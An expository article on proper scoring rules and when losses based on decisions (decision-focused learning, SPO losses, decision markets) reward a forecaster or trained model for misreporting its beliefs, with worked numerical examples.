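# When losses based on decision outcomes reward a forecaster for misreporting its beliefs

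## How a scoring rule can reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to judge weather forecasts, and economists later used them to elicit people's beliefs. In machine learning, they serve as training objectives. A computer adjusts a model's parameters until the average score on past cases stops improving. A forecaster that gains from a high score has a reason to choose whichever forecast it expects to score best. Under a *proper* scoring rule, the score never gives it a reason to misreport its beliefs, because no report has a higher expected score than the probabilities it believes.

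People usually want forecasts to help them choose something. A hospital asks for a prognosis before it picks a treatment, and a company asks for sales forecasts before it picks a product. They might then judge the forecaster by the loss that came from acting on the forecast, or only by how the chosen option turned out. Two bodies of theory seem to disagree about whether this rewards honesty. One contains proofs that losses computed from decisions are proper, meaning that an honest forecast minimizes the forecaster's expected loss, although they leave much of the forecast unconstrained. The other contains proofs that a forecaster can do better by misreporting its beliefs when someone acts on the forecast. Both build on the ordinary theory of scoring, in which the score doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

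### Beliefs, reports and expected scores

Suppose an event has m possible outcomes. The forecaster's *belief* is a probability q(i) for each outcome i, and its *report* is the probability p(i) it states for each. A *misreport* is a report that differs from the belief. If outcome i occurs, the forecaster receives the score S(p, i). Before the event, it can calculate only its *expected score*, the average of S(p, i) over the outcomes, weighted by its beliefs q(i).

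Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if, for every possible belief q, a forecaster who holds q gets an expected score from reporting q at least as high as from any other report. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper because lying gains nothing, but it isn't strictly proper and gives the forecaster no reason to tell the truth.

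The idea came out of weather forecasting. Glenn Brier proposed a quadratic rule in 1950, aiming to prevent dishonest forecasters from gaming it, and I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic one in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general condition in 1956. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he would state his actual subjective probabilities.

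Scoring rules follow one of two sign conventions. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward, while most recent work treats it as a penalty, which Waghmare and Ziegel admit should be called a loss. If "score" refers only to the reward and "loss" only to the penalty, higher scores and lower losses are better, and changing the sign converts one into the other.

Brier's rule, written as a reward, is the *quadratic score*:

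S(p, i) = 2p(i) − [p(1)² + p(2)² + … + p(m)²]

Good's rule is the *logarithmic score*, S(p, i) = ln p(i), the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome i that occurred. Both rules are strictly proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, the squared probabilities sum to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. She receives 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. If she reports 0.9 instead, she receives 0.98 if it rains and −0.62 if it stays dry, so her expected score falls to 0.50.

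For comparison, consider two other rules. The *linear score* pays the forecaster the probability that she gave to what happened. The *zero-one score* pays 1 if the outcome that she called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise, with the payment split in a tie. Her expected scores, all at a belief of 0.7, are these:

| Reported chance of rain | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Zero-one | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
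| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | −0.61 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | minus infinity | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The expected quadratic and logarithmic scores are highest when the forecaster reports honestly. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but every report above one half has the same expected score. The linear score is improper, although it looks like the most natural rule. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects a linear score of 0.70 for reporting certainty and 0.58 for reporting honestly.

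Improper rules are easy to adopt by accident. Gneiting and Raftery show that under the linear score, a forecaster whose belief is a standard normal curve expects a better score from reporting a uniform distribution packed closely around zero. They find a similar fault in a criterion that statisticians have used to choose between models, which adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to the forecast's variance. A forecaster who wants a low total will report a single value with no uncertainty. Weather services often rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast to get a "skill score", which is generally improper even if the original rule is proper.

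Under the quadratic score, a forecaster with belief q who reports p has an expected score equal to the sum of the squared probabilities in q minus the squared distance between p and q. The first term does not depend on the report, so any move away from q lowers the expected score. If the forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7 but reports 0.9, the probabilities of rain and dry weather each shift by 0.2, which lowers the expected score by 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, from 0.58 to 0.50. Under the logarithmic score, a misreport lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory of how far one distribution lies from another. This divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a forecaster who thinks dry weather is possible reports a probability of 1.0 for rain.

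### Why convexity gives honesty

A single theorem describes all the proper rules. McCarthy stated a version in 1956 and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. In the same year Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's result with the tools of convex analysis, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave it a simpler and more general form. For a yes-or-no event, where p is the reported probability of "yes", a scoring rule is proper exactly when some convex function G satisfies

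S(p, yes) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

S(p, no) = G(p) − pG′(p)

where G′(p) is the slope of G at p. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph bends upward everywhere and has no straight stretches. With m outcomes the formula becomes S(p, i) = G(p) − Σ G′ⱼ(p)p(j) + G′ᵢ(p), where the sum runs over all outcomes j and G′ⱼ is the slope in the direction of outcome j. (The theorem covers rules whose scores are finite, except that an outcome with a reported probability of zero may bring minus infinity.)

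Each report fixes two scores in advance, such as 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry. Plotted against the forecaster's belief in rain, the expected score for that report is a straight line that rises from 0.02 at a belief of zero to 0.82 at a belief of one. Each report has its own line, and a forecaster who wants the best expected score chooses the report whose line is highest at her belief. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, observe that the best attainable expected score is a convex function of the belief because it is a maximum of straight lines.

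The argument also works in reverse. Start with a convex curve G and let each report p correspond to the line tangent to the curve at p. No tangent rises above the curve. At a belief of q, the tangent drawn at q meets the curve, so no other tangent is higher there, and reporting q scores at least as well as any other report. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so reporting q scores strictly better than any other report.

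The quadratic score comes from the curve G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which has height 0.82 and slope 1.6 at p = 0.9. Between 0.9 and a belief of 0.7, the tangent at 0.9 falls by 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, to the 0.50 in the table, while the curve's height at 0.7 is 0.58. The zero-one score comes from a curve made of two straight lines that meet at one half. Every report above one half shares the same line, so a forecaster has no reason to prefer one of them to another. Under the linear score, the line for an honest report of 0.7 is below the line for a report of 1.0 at that belief, so no convex curve can have the lines for honest reports as its tangents.

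*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows the loss on the same diagram as the gap, at the outcome that occurred, between the curve and the tangent drawn at the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 0.7 for rain has a loss of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it stays dry.

### Belief and misreport in a trained model

A person can think one thing and say another. A trained model is a function that turns inputs into probabilities, and it may contain nothing that answers to a private opinion. The theory still supplies a standard for its output. Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem on forecasts made from inputs: a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if the best average score goes, whatever the data, only to the model whose output for each input matches the actual distribution of outcomes given that input. (Machine-learning researchers call such rules proper losses,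 and the familiar method of maximum likelihood is the case of the logarithmic score.)

Suppose a model forecasts rain from barometer readings, and rain follows a certain reading 70 per cent of the time. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on the quadratic or the logarithmic score brings the output for that reading to about 0.7. Training on the linear score drives the output to 1.0, because the average score at an output of r is 0.3 + 0.4r, which increases with r.

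Here, a model's "belief" is the set of probabilities that its inputs and training support, and a misreport is an output that differs from them. Under this definition, a model can misreport without intending to and without storing the figure 0.7 anywhere inside it.

Models also miss the right probabilities when they have too little data or are too rigid. Proper rules don't fully prevent these errors, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules may rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even on unlimited data. More data and a more flexible model shrink these errors, but they don't correct a misreport that the objective rewards. Under the linear score, they would only bring the output closer to 1.0.

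### The forecaster cannot influence the event

Every row of the table above used the same belief, a 0.7 chance of rain. That is legitimate only if the forecaster's report doesn't affect the chance of rain. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe forecasting as a game against Nature, in which the player quotes a distribution and Nature then reveals a value. The player's expected penalty is an average over her beliefs about that value, and her quote doesn't change those beliefs. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption and that McCarthy stated it in 1956 as a condition that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast "can influence the predicted event".

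Even a strictly proper scoring rule can reward a false report if the report affects the outcome. In an invented example, a published forecast that a bank will fail frightens its depositors, so that a reported probability of p makes the true probability of failure 0.4 + 0.4p. The only accurate report is two-thirds, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.56. A report of 1.0 raises the true probability to only 0.8, but its expected score is higher, at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.60. In the diagram, each report now changes both the line and the point at which to read it, so the forecaster no longer compares lines at one fixed belief.

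The theory also routinely relies on this assumption to add to a score any amount that depends only on the outcome, such as a bonus of one unit whenever it rains, without changing the forecaster's incentives. The forecaster gets or misses the bonus regardless of its report. But if the report can affect the outcome, the bonus rewards the forecaster for bringing that outcome about.

A small outside incentive is enough to make a forecaster misreport slightly. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.71 loses just 0.0002 on average. If the forecaster also gained 0.4 from an outside interest for each unit by which the report exceeded the belief, the best report would be 0.8, which gains 0.04 from outside and loses 0.02 in score. A proper score guarantees honesty only when the forecaster can gain or lose nothing else by the report, and influence over the event is one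 way the report can bring other gains or losses.

People can act on a forecast without breaking the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In the set-up that McCarthy recalled in his letter, the weatherman's client chose an action and received a payoff that depended on both the action and the weather, but the action could not change the weather. When a doctor chooses a treatment based on a prognosis, however, the treatment changes the patient's chances, so the prognosis affects the recovery it predicts.

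## The case that decision losses are already proper

McCarthy's weatherman served a client whose action could not change the weather. For clients like this, statisticians can score a forecaster by what the client loses by acting on the forecast. This score is proper for any decision the client faces, however lopsided the losses. Leonard Savage made the connection in 1971, and later authors have proved it again in a few lines.

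### Turning a decision into a score

Suppose a client must choose an action a before learning the outcome i, and then suffers a loss L(a, i). The *Bayes act* under a probability distribution is the action with the lowest expected loss. The client treats the forecaster's reported distribution p as correct and chooses the Bayes act for p, written a(p). If several actions tie, the client decides in advance which one to take. Dawid and Musio turn this into a scoring rule by scoring the forecaster by the client's loss, L(a(p), i), which is called the *decision loss*.

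To see that it is proper, let the forecaster believe q, and write L(a; q) for the expected loss of action a under q.

- An honest report leads to a(q), whose expected loss L(a(q); q) is the lowest that any action has under q.
- Any other report p leads to some action a(p), so its expected loss L(a(p); q) is at least as high.

The forecaster therefore cannot do better than to report its beliefs truthfully. Misreporting can only steer the client away from the action the forecaster itself considers best. The proof works for any number of outcomes and any loss function for which a best action exists.

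Conversely, every proper score is the decision loss of some decision problem, as Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating*. In one such problem, the client's possible actions are the reports themselves, and the loss from each report is its score. Because the score is proper, the honest report is a Bayes act, so the decision loss of this problem is the original score. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, state the correspondence for scores and payoffs between 0 and 1.

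Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call the step from decisions to scores a "revelation principle", because the forecaster reveals its belief and the scoring rule then applies the best decision for that belief. They also prove that information, such as a barometer reading, raises the expected score by exactly as much as it raises the expected payoff of the decision.

The converse doesn't show that any actual client faces the decision problem in its proof, which consists of announcing a probability and getting paid for it.

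### A flood forecast that leaves the probability loose

Suppose a household can pay 1 to protect itself against a flood, and a flood costs it 5 if it is unprotected. If the chance of a flood is p, the expected loss without protection is 5p, which is more than 1 when p is above 0.2. The household therefore protects itself whenever the reported chance is above 0.2.

A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3 expects a loss of 1 from any report above 0.2, because the household then pays for protection whatever happens. Any report below 0.2 leaves the household unprotected, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The forecaster therefore has a reason to report above 0.2, which leads the household to the right action, but no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.21 or 0.99.

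Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, describe how a choice between two actions generally produces a threshold rule, which gives all reports on the same side of the threshold the same score. In the diagram of tangents, where the score is the negative of the loss, each action has one straight line. The line for protection is flat at −1, and the line for going without falls from 0 to −5 as the belief rises from 0 to 1. They cross at a belief of 0.2. The best attainable score follows the higher line, so it has two straight stretches and one kink.

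More actions add more kinks. If the household could also buy a few sandbags, there would be a third line, and the forecaster would have to place its report within a narrower range. But a finite list of actions can never make the rule strictly proper, because there are infinitely many probabilities and some of them must share an action. Strict properness requires every belief to lead to a different action, as it might if the household could build a wall of any height and the best height rose steadily with the chance of a flood.

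Large errors can therefore leave a client no worse off. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts a 0.4 chance of rain on half of the days and 0.6 on the others, while the actual frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. Someone who takes an umbrella at 0.5 or above, and who cares only about matching the weather, takes it on the same days as they would with correct forecasts, so the average error of 0.2 does them no harm.

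Near the threshold, tiny errors can lead to large losses. Hartline and colleagues imagine a forecaster who reports 50.01 per cent on days when it never rains and 49.99 per cent on days when it always does. The same umbrella carrier, following these forecasts, makes the wrong choice every day. With a constant forecast of 50 per cent, which differs from these reports by only 0.01 percentage points, the carrier would be right half the time.

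### From one client to many

A forecaster often serves clients with different thresholds and cannot tailor its report to each. In units where an unprotected flood costs 1, protection costs c, which is between 0 and 1 and differs between clients. Each client protects when the report p is at least c. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this cost model to work by Angstrom in 1922.

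A client's *regret* is its loss minus the loss it would have had if it had known the outcome in advance. If a flood comes, clients with c at or below p have protected themselves and have no regret. Those with c above p have lost 1 when they could have paid c, so each has a regret of 1 − c. If no flood comes, the clients who protected themselves have wasted c, and the others have no regret. When the values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average regret is

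flood: ∫ (1 − c) dc from c = p to 1, which equals (1 − p)²/2

no flood: ∫ c dc from c = 0 to p, which equals p²/2

Both results are half the squared error of the forecast. This abstract penalty for inaccuracy is thus an average of ordinary decision losses. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score is 1 minus twice the squared error, or Brier score, so the two scores rank reports identically. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) gives the same identity. Flores and colleagues credit it to Shuford and co-authors in 1966 but omit the factor of one half, which does not affect the ranking of forecasts.

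Replacing loss with regret doesn't change the forecaster's incentives here, because for each client the two differ by an amount that depends only on the outcome (c if there is a flood and zero otherwise).

The derivation also shows which clients a misreport harms. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.3 and reports 0.5. The misreport changes the actions only of clients with c between 0.3 and 0.5, who protect themselves when they otherwise would not. A client with c = 0.4 pays 0.4 to avoid an expected loss of 0.3, and loses 0.1 on average. Over the whole population, the excess loss from reporting p while believing q is (p − q)²/2, or 0.02 here. Every misreport harms some clients and benefits none, so the average loss is strictly proper even though no single client's loss is.

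Other populations of clients produce other scores. If the weight on clients with cost c is 1/[c(1 − c)], the same integrals give −ln p after a flood and −ln(1 − p) otherwise, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. This weights most heavily the clients whose protection is either very cheap or nearly as expensive as the flood. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) presents these threshold losses as the building blocks of proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events. The resulting rule is strictly proper when some weight lies between every two different probabilities.

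The zero-one score puts all the weight on a single client with c = 0.5. In machine learning, its average is a classifier's accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, accuracy was the most common measure, used in more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers. Using accuracy amounts to assuming that false alarms and missed cases are equally bad.

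An even spread of clients isn't always realistic either. Assel and co-authors objected in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to trade-offs that no clinician would consider, for instance when the relevant thresholds for a biopsy lie between 5 and 20 per cent. Flores and colleagues accept the point and propose averaging regret only over the plausible range. This fits the score to its users, but brings back some of the looseness. The table gives the excess expected loss for a forecaster who believes 0.3, with the cost of an unprotected flood set at 1:

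| Report | One client, c = 0.2 | Clients spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.20 | Clients spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.031 |
| 0.15 | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| 0.30 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.180 |

If all the clients' thresholds lie between 0.05 and 0.20, a forecaster who believes 0.3 can report 0.9 without changing its loss, because no threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9 and every client makes the same decision either way. Serving many clients therefore encourages full honesty only to the extent that their thresholds cover the range of probabilities.

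Another version of the argument concerns the worst-off client instead of the average one. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a probability of 0.4 happen 40 per cent of the time, and so on for every other probability it reports. Hu and Wu measure the largest loss that miscalibration causes any client with payoffs between 0 and 1, which is zero only when the forecasts are calibrated. In their umbrella example, a farmer who can pay 0.3 to protect a crop from rain damage of 1 will do so on days with a forecast of 0.4. It rains on only 20 per cent of those days, so the farmer pays 0.3 to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. This wastes 0.1 on each of those days, or 0.05 per day over the whole period.

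Foster and Hart prove that a forecasting procedure is calibrated in the long run if and only if no client with bounded payoffs could do better by using some other fixed rule to turn the forecasts into actions. Calibration is still weaker than honesty, because a forecaster that ignores its barometer and reports the yearly frequency of rain every day is calibrated but withholds what it knows. The averaged loss penalizes this forecaster whenever its belief for the day differs from the yearly frequency.

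### Training a predictor on its decisions

In *decision-focused learning*, engineers train a predictor on the quality of the decisions made from its predictions, either instead of or as well as the accuracy of those predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) presented an influential version in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. They consider problems in which a computer predicts a list of costs and then finds the cheapest permitted plan, such as a delivery route, an inventory schedule or an investment portfolio.

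For a delivery route, let t be the list of actual travel times on each road, t̂ the predicted times, and w a plan that specifies how much to use each road. The total time t·w is the sum of each road's travel time multiplied by its use. Let w(t) be the quickest plan when the times are t. The "smart predict-then-optimize" loss, or *SPO loss*, is

SPO(t̂, t) = t·w(t̂) − t·w(t)

This is the time that the driver loses by following the prediction, compared with the best plan in hindsight.

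Suppose road A takes 26 minutes on 60 per cent of days and 10 minutes on the others, while road B always takes 25. If the forecaster predicts the mean times, 19.6 minutes for A and 25 for B, the driver takes A. A is one minute slower than B on 60 per cent of days, so the expected SPO loss is 0.6. With any prediction that leads the driver to take B, the driver loses 15 minutes on the other 40 per cent of days, for an expected loss of 6.

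The true mean minimizes the expected SPO loss for the same reason that an honest report minimizes any expected decision loss. The first term, t·w(t̂), is linear in the travel times, so a plan's expected time is its total time when every travel time equals its mean. The plan computed from the mean minimizes that total. The second term, t·w(t), doesn't depend on the prediction.

Many other predictions also minimize the SPO loss. Multiplying all the predicted times by ten gives absurd predictions of 196 and 250 minutes, but the driver still takes road A, so the loss doesn't change. Minimizing the SPO loss also never requires predicting more than the mean, so it doesn't reveal how variable the times on road A are.

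Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the looseness with 20 observations of two roads, each with a cost that is a curved function of a single input. They fit one straight line to each road's cost. Lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver sometimes takes the wrong road. The lines that minimize the SPO loss look nothing like the data but lead the driver to the right road in every case. Any pair of lines does equally well if it crosses at an input between 0.8 and 0.9 and correctly predicts which road is cheaper on each side of the crossing.

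Predicting zero for every road makes all plans tie. If the loss then scored whichever tied plan turned out best, predicting zero would always score perfectly. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by scoring the worst of the tied plans instead. Under that rule, predicting the mean is guaranteed to minimize the expected loss only if a single plan is best at the mean.

The SPO loss is also hard to train on. In the road example, a small change in a prediction usually leaves the plan as it was, so a training algorithm gets no indication of which way to adjust the model, and then at some point the plan switches and the loss jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace it with a convex surrogate, *SPO+*:

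SPO+(t̂, t) = max over w of [(t − 2t̂)·w] + 2t̂·w(t) − t·w(t)

where the maximum runs over all permitted plans. The surrogate is never below the SPO loss, and because it is convex in the prediction, a training algorithm can work downhill without getting stuck in a local minimum of the loss.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing the expected SPO+ loss also minimizes the expected SPO loss if the distribution of costs is continuous and symmetric about its mean. The result assumes full knowledge of that distribution. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) later bounded how far the SPO loss can be above its minimum when the SPO+ loss is close to its own minimum. SPO+ is still used, for example in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026).

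The SPO loss is proper for the mean, but its surrogate, SPO+, can reward a false prediction when costs are skewed rather than symmetric. The two roads are an example. Let d be the predicted number of minutes by which A is faster than B. SPO+ is g − 2d on a day when A is faster by g minutes and g + 2d on a day when B is faster by g, with negative values set to zero. The honest prediction has d = 5.4 and an expected SPO+ loss of 0.6 × 11.8 + 0.4 × 4.2 = 8.76. A prediction of 25.5 minutes for A and 25 for B has d = −0.5 and a lower expected loss of 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, although it sends the driver down the road that is 5.4 minutes slower on average.

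### Adding a strictly proper loss

The standard way to tie down the probabilities is to add a second loss. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, prove that mixing a proper loss with any positive amount of a strictly proper one produces a strictly proper loss. Let the mixed loss be

(1 − w) × (strictly proper loss) + w × (decision loss)

where w is now a weight of at least 0 and less than 1. Compare the belief q with any other report. The strictly proper loss has a higher expected value for the other report, and its weight is above zero. The decision loss has an expected value at least as high for the other report as for q. The sum is therefore higher for every report except q.

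In the flood example, a forecaster who believes 0.3 expects the same decision loss from reporting 0.3 or 0.9. Adding squared error with a weight of 0.01 makes the expected loss from reporting 0.9 higher by 0.01 × 0.6² = 0.0036, so 0.3 becomes the only best report. This penalty is tiny and proportional to the weight, so even a small outside incentive could outweigh it.

Approximations in training can matter for the same reason. Raeth and Ludwig study models that represent a forecast by M random samples and compute the client's action from those samples. The resulting action is slightly wrong, which shifts the best forecast under the mixed loss away from the truth. They show that if the best actions are sharply defined, a squared distance between this forecast and the truth is at most proportional to w/[(1 − w)M]. The bound tightens with more samples and loosens as the decision loss gets more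 weight w. Experiments are still needed to show how well mixed losses work in practice.

### What the proof assumes

The short proof assumes that the forecaster can report any distribution, including its belief. In the example with two straight lines, no line can match the curved costs exactly, so the forecaster can't make the honest prediction.

The argument also assumes that the forecaster is scored with the same loss that the client minimizes. In the household example, a threshold of 0.2 minimizes expected loss when the two losses are 1 and 5, and the forecaster is scored with those same losses.

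Finally, the proof assumes that the client's action doesn't change the probability of the event. This is why the expected losses L(a(q); q) and L(a(p); q) use the same belief q even though the actions differ. The assumption holds for a household's sandbags, which don't change the chance that the river will rise, but not for the doctor's treatment.

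## The case that acting on a forecast makes lying pay

A doctor choosing between a drug and surgery needs a forecast of the patient's chance of recovery with each. Only the forecast for the chosen treatment can be scored. If the doctor prescribes the drug, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with surgery.

The theory of decision markets deals with forecasters in this position. An expert reports the probability that each available action will succeed. The decision maker takes the action with the highest reported probability, a rule the literature calls *MAX*. Once the result is known, the expert receives a score for the accuracy of the forecast for that action alone. The expert cares only about getting a high score, yet can often score better by lying, even under the strictly proper scores that make honesty the best policy for a weather forecaster.

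### Bets that lapse when the choice goes the other way

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in a 1999 article, but he had already described the kind of bet they rely on in *Policy Markets* in 1996. In his example, people bet on whether the United States will go to war, and all bets are cancelled if Bill Clinton loses the election. The price is an estimate of the probability of war if Clinton wins. A second market, whose bets are cancelled if he wins, gives an estimate of the probability of war if he loses. A voter who wants to avoid war can compare the two prices.

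Hanson also described a way to avoid the paperwork of refunds. One trader could give an asset that pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows, and the other could give some fraction of an asset that pays $1 if Clinton wins. If Clinton loses, both assets are worthless, so neither trader owes a refund.

Under the 1999 proposal, a decision maker opens one market for each action, compares the final prices and takes the action that looks best. The markets for the rejected actions are void, so a trader who corrects a price in one of them earns nothing. Hanson had argued in 1996 that anyone who thinks a price is wrong should expect to make money from a trade that helps correct it, but this holds only in markets that pay out.

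Hanson recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he worried from the start about a different problem, which he calls decision selection bias. It can arise even if every trader is honest, when new information comes out after the market has set its prices but before the decision. Suppose a board will go through with a merger only if an audit, due next month, turns out well. Traders who bet today on profits after a merger must assume that the audit went well, so the price makes the merger itself look better than it is.

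Chen, Kash and colleagues note in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that Hanson did not analyze incentives in his proposal. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm did so in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), for both a single expert and a market.

### An expert who prefers the predictable action

In Othman and Sandholm's example, an expert believes that action A has a 0.5 chance of success and action B a 0.25 chance. The decision maker follows MAX and pays the expert by the logarithmic score. The figures below use base-10 logarithms and add 1 to every score to make it positive, neither of which affects the comparison.

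| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | A | 0.699 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | B | 0.756 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.6 | B | 0.646 |

The expert does best by lowering its report for A to 0.2. The decision maker then chooses B, and the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The expert isn't penalized for the false report about A, because nobody will compare it with a result. Raising the report for B to 0.6 would also lead the decision maker to choose B, but the expert would then be scored on the exaggerated forecast.

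The expert prefers B because its outcome is easier to predict, and a score for accuracy rewards correctly expecting failure as much as correctly expecting success. Action A is equally likely to succeed or fail, so an honest forecast of it scores 0.699 either way. An honest forecast of B scores 0.875 when B fails, which happens three times out of four, and 0.398 when it succeeds.

The same thing happens under any *symmetric* strictly proper score, which gives the same score to a forecast of p followed by success as to a forecast of 1 − p followed by failure. Let G(p), the convex curve from the diagram of tangents, be the expected score for honestly forecasting an action with success probability p. Symmetry makes G(p) equal to G(1 − p), so the curve is lowest at one half and rises towards both ends. The expert therefore wants the decision maker to take the action whose success probability is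 furthest from one half, whereas the decision maker wants the one with the highest probability.

The expert wants a high score, and the decision maker wants the action most likely to succeed. These aims agree when every action is more likely to succeed than to fail, but they can conflict badly when some action is likely to fail. Suppose an expert knows that one treatment works 90 per cent of the time and another works 2 per cent of the time. Under the quadratic score, the expected score for an honest forecast is G(0.9) = 0.82 if the first treatment is chosen and G(0.02) ≈ 0.96 if the second is. The expert therefore gains by reporting that the good treatment never works, because the decision maker will then choose the other one.

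To remove this temptation under MAX, the expected score G(p) must increase throughout from p = 0 to p = 1, so that a better action always gives the expert a higher expected score. No symmetric score can do this, but Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric one that works for a single expert.

### Why no score can test every forecast

Even an expert who doesn't want to influence the choice may have no reason to be honest about the rejected actions. Othman and Sandholm's first theorem concerns *deterministic* decision rules, which always choose the same action for the same report. They prove that no such rule has a strictly proper score, so no payment formula can make the fully honest report better than every other report.

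The theorem follows from a counting argument. Suppose there are two actions, the drug and surgery, and the expert may give each of them one of ten probabilities, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible reports. We can label each report with the action it leads to and the probability it gives for that action. There are only 2 × 10 = 20 labels, so at least two different reports share one. Suppose two such reports, P and Q, both lead to the drug. They give the same probability for the drug and differ only about surgery.

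Now compare an expert who believes P with an expert who believes Q.

- Both hold the same belief about the drug, and whichever of the two reports they give, the drug's result is the only one that anyone will see. Reporting P therefore has the same expected score for both experts, and so does reporting Q.
- A strictly proper score would have to make P the better report for the expert who believes P, and Q the better report for the expert who believes Q.

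The two conditions cannot both hold. The proof works for any payment formula, including one that depends on what the expert reported about surgery. It doesn't rely on MAX, so it also applies to a decision maker who takes the action with the second-highest forecast.

The same problem arises with some random decision rules. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the result to rules under which two reports can differ only about actions that have no chance of selection and still lead to the same choice probabilities. For example, if a manager tosses a coin between the two best-looking of three candidates, the forecast for the third can change without affecting anything. For markets, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that a strictly proper score exists if and only if the decision rule has full support, meaning every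 action has some chance of selection whatever the report.

The theorem is compatible with good decisions, because an expert who honestly reports the best action and gives arbitrary lower numbers for the others still leads the decision maker to the right choice. Those numbers do harm if the decision maker relies on them later, for instance when the drug runs out and the doctor has to use the forecast for surgery instead.

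### How a trader profits from the wrong investment

In a market, many people contribute to the same forecasts. One common design, also due to Hanson, keeps a single public forecast that traders revise in turn. Each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. In an ordinary prediction market the trader can't affect the score of the old forecast, so a strictly proper score still gives her a reason to state her belief. (She might do otherwise if she planned to trade again, since she could mislead other traders and later profit from correcting them. The examples below leave this aside.)

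Chen and Kash point out that this reasoning fails in a decision market, because a trader's report can change which action the decision maker takes, and therefore which of the earlier forecasts hers is scored against.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market's current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader believes solar's chance is only 1/3 but agrees with the forecast for wind. The company uses MAX and the quadratic score.

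| | Solar | Wind | Company invests in | Trader's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 1/3 | 2/5 | Wind | 0 |
| Misreport | 1/3 | 0 | Solar | 2/9 |

If she reports honestly, she moves the company from solar to wind, which benefits the company. But she is paid nothing, because she hasn't changed the forecast for wind and the company voids the solar market, where she made her correction.

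If she calls wind hopeless, the company invests in solar, and her correction to the solar forecast is scored. Lowering the forecast chance of a solar profit from 2/3 to 1/3 raises her quadratic score by 2/3 if solar makes a loss and lowers it by 2/3 if solar makes a profit. She thinks a loss is twice as likely as a profit, so she expects to gain (2/3 × 2/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 2/9.

Without her, the company would have invested in solar. After her misreport it still does, and it also pays her 2/9 on average. In return it gets an accurate forecast for solar, the investment it should have rejected. Solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit, and the company misses a better investment with a 2/5 chance.

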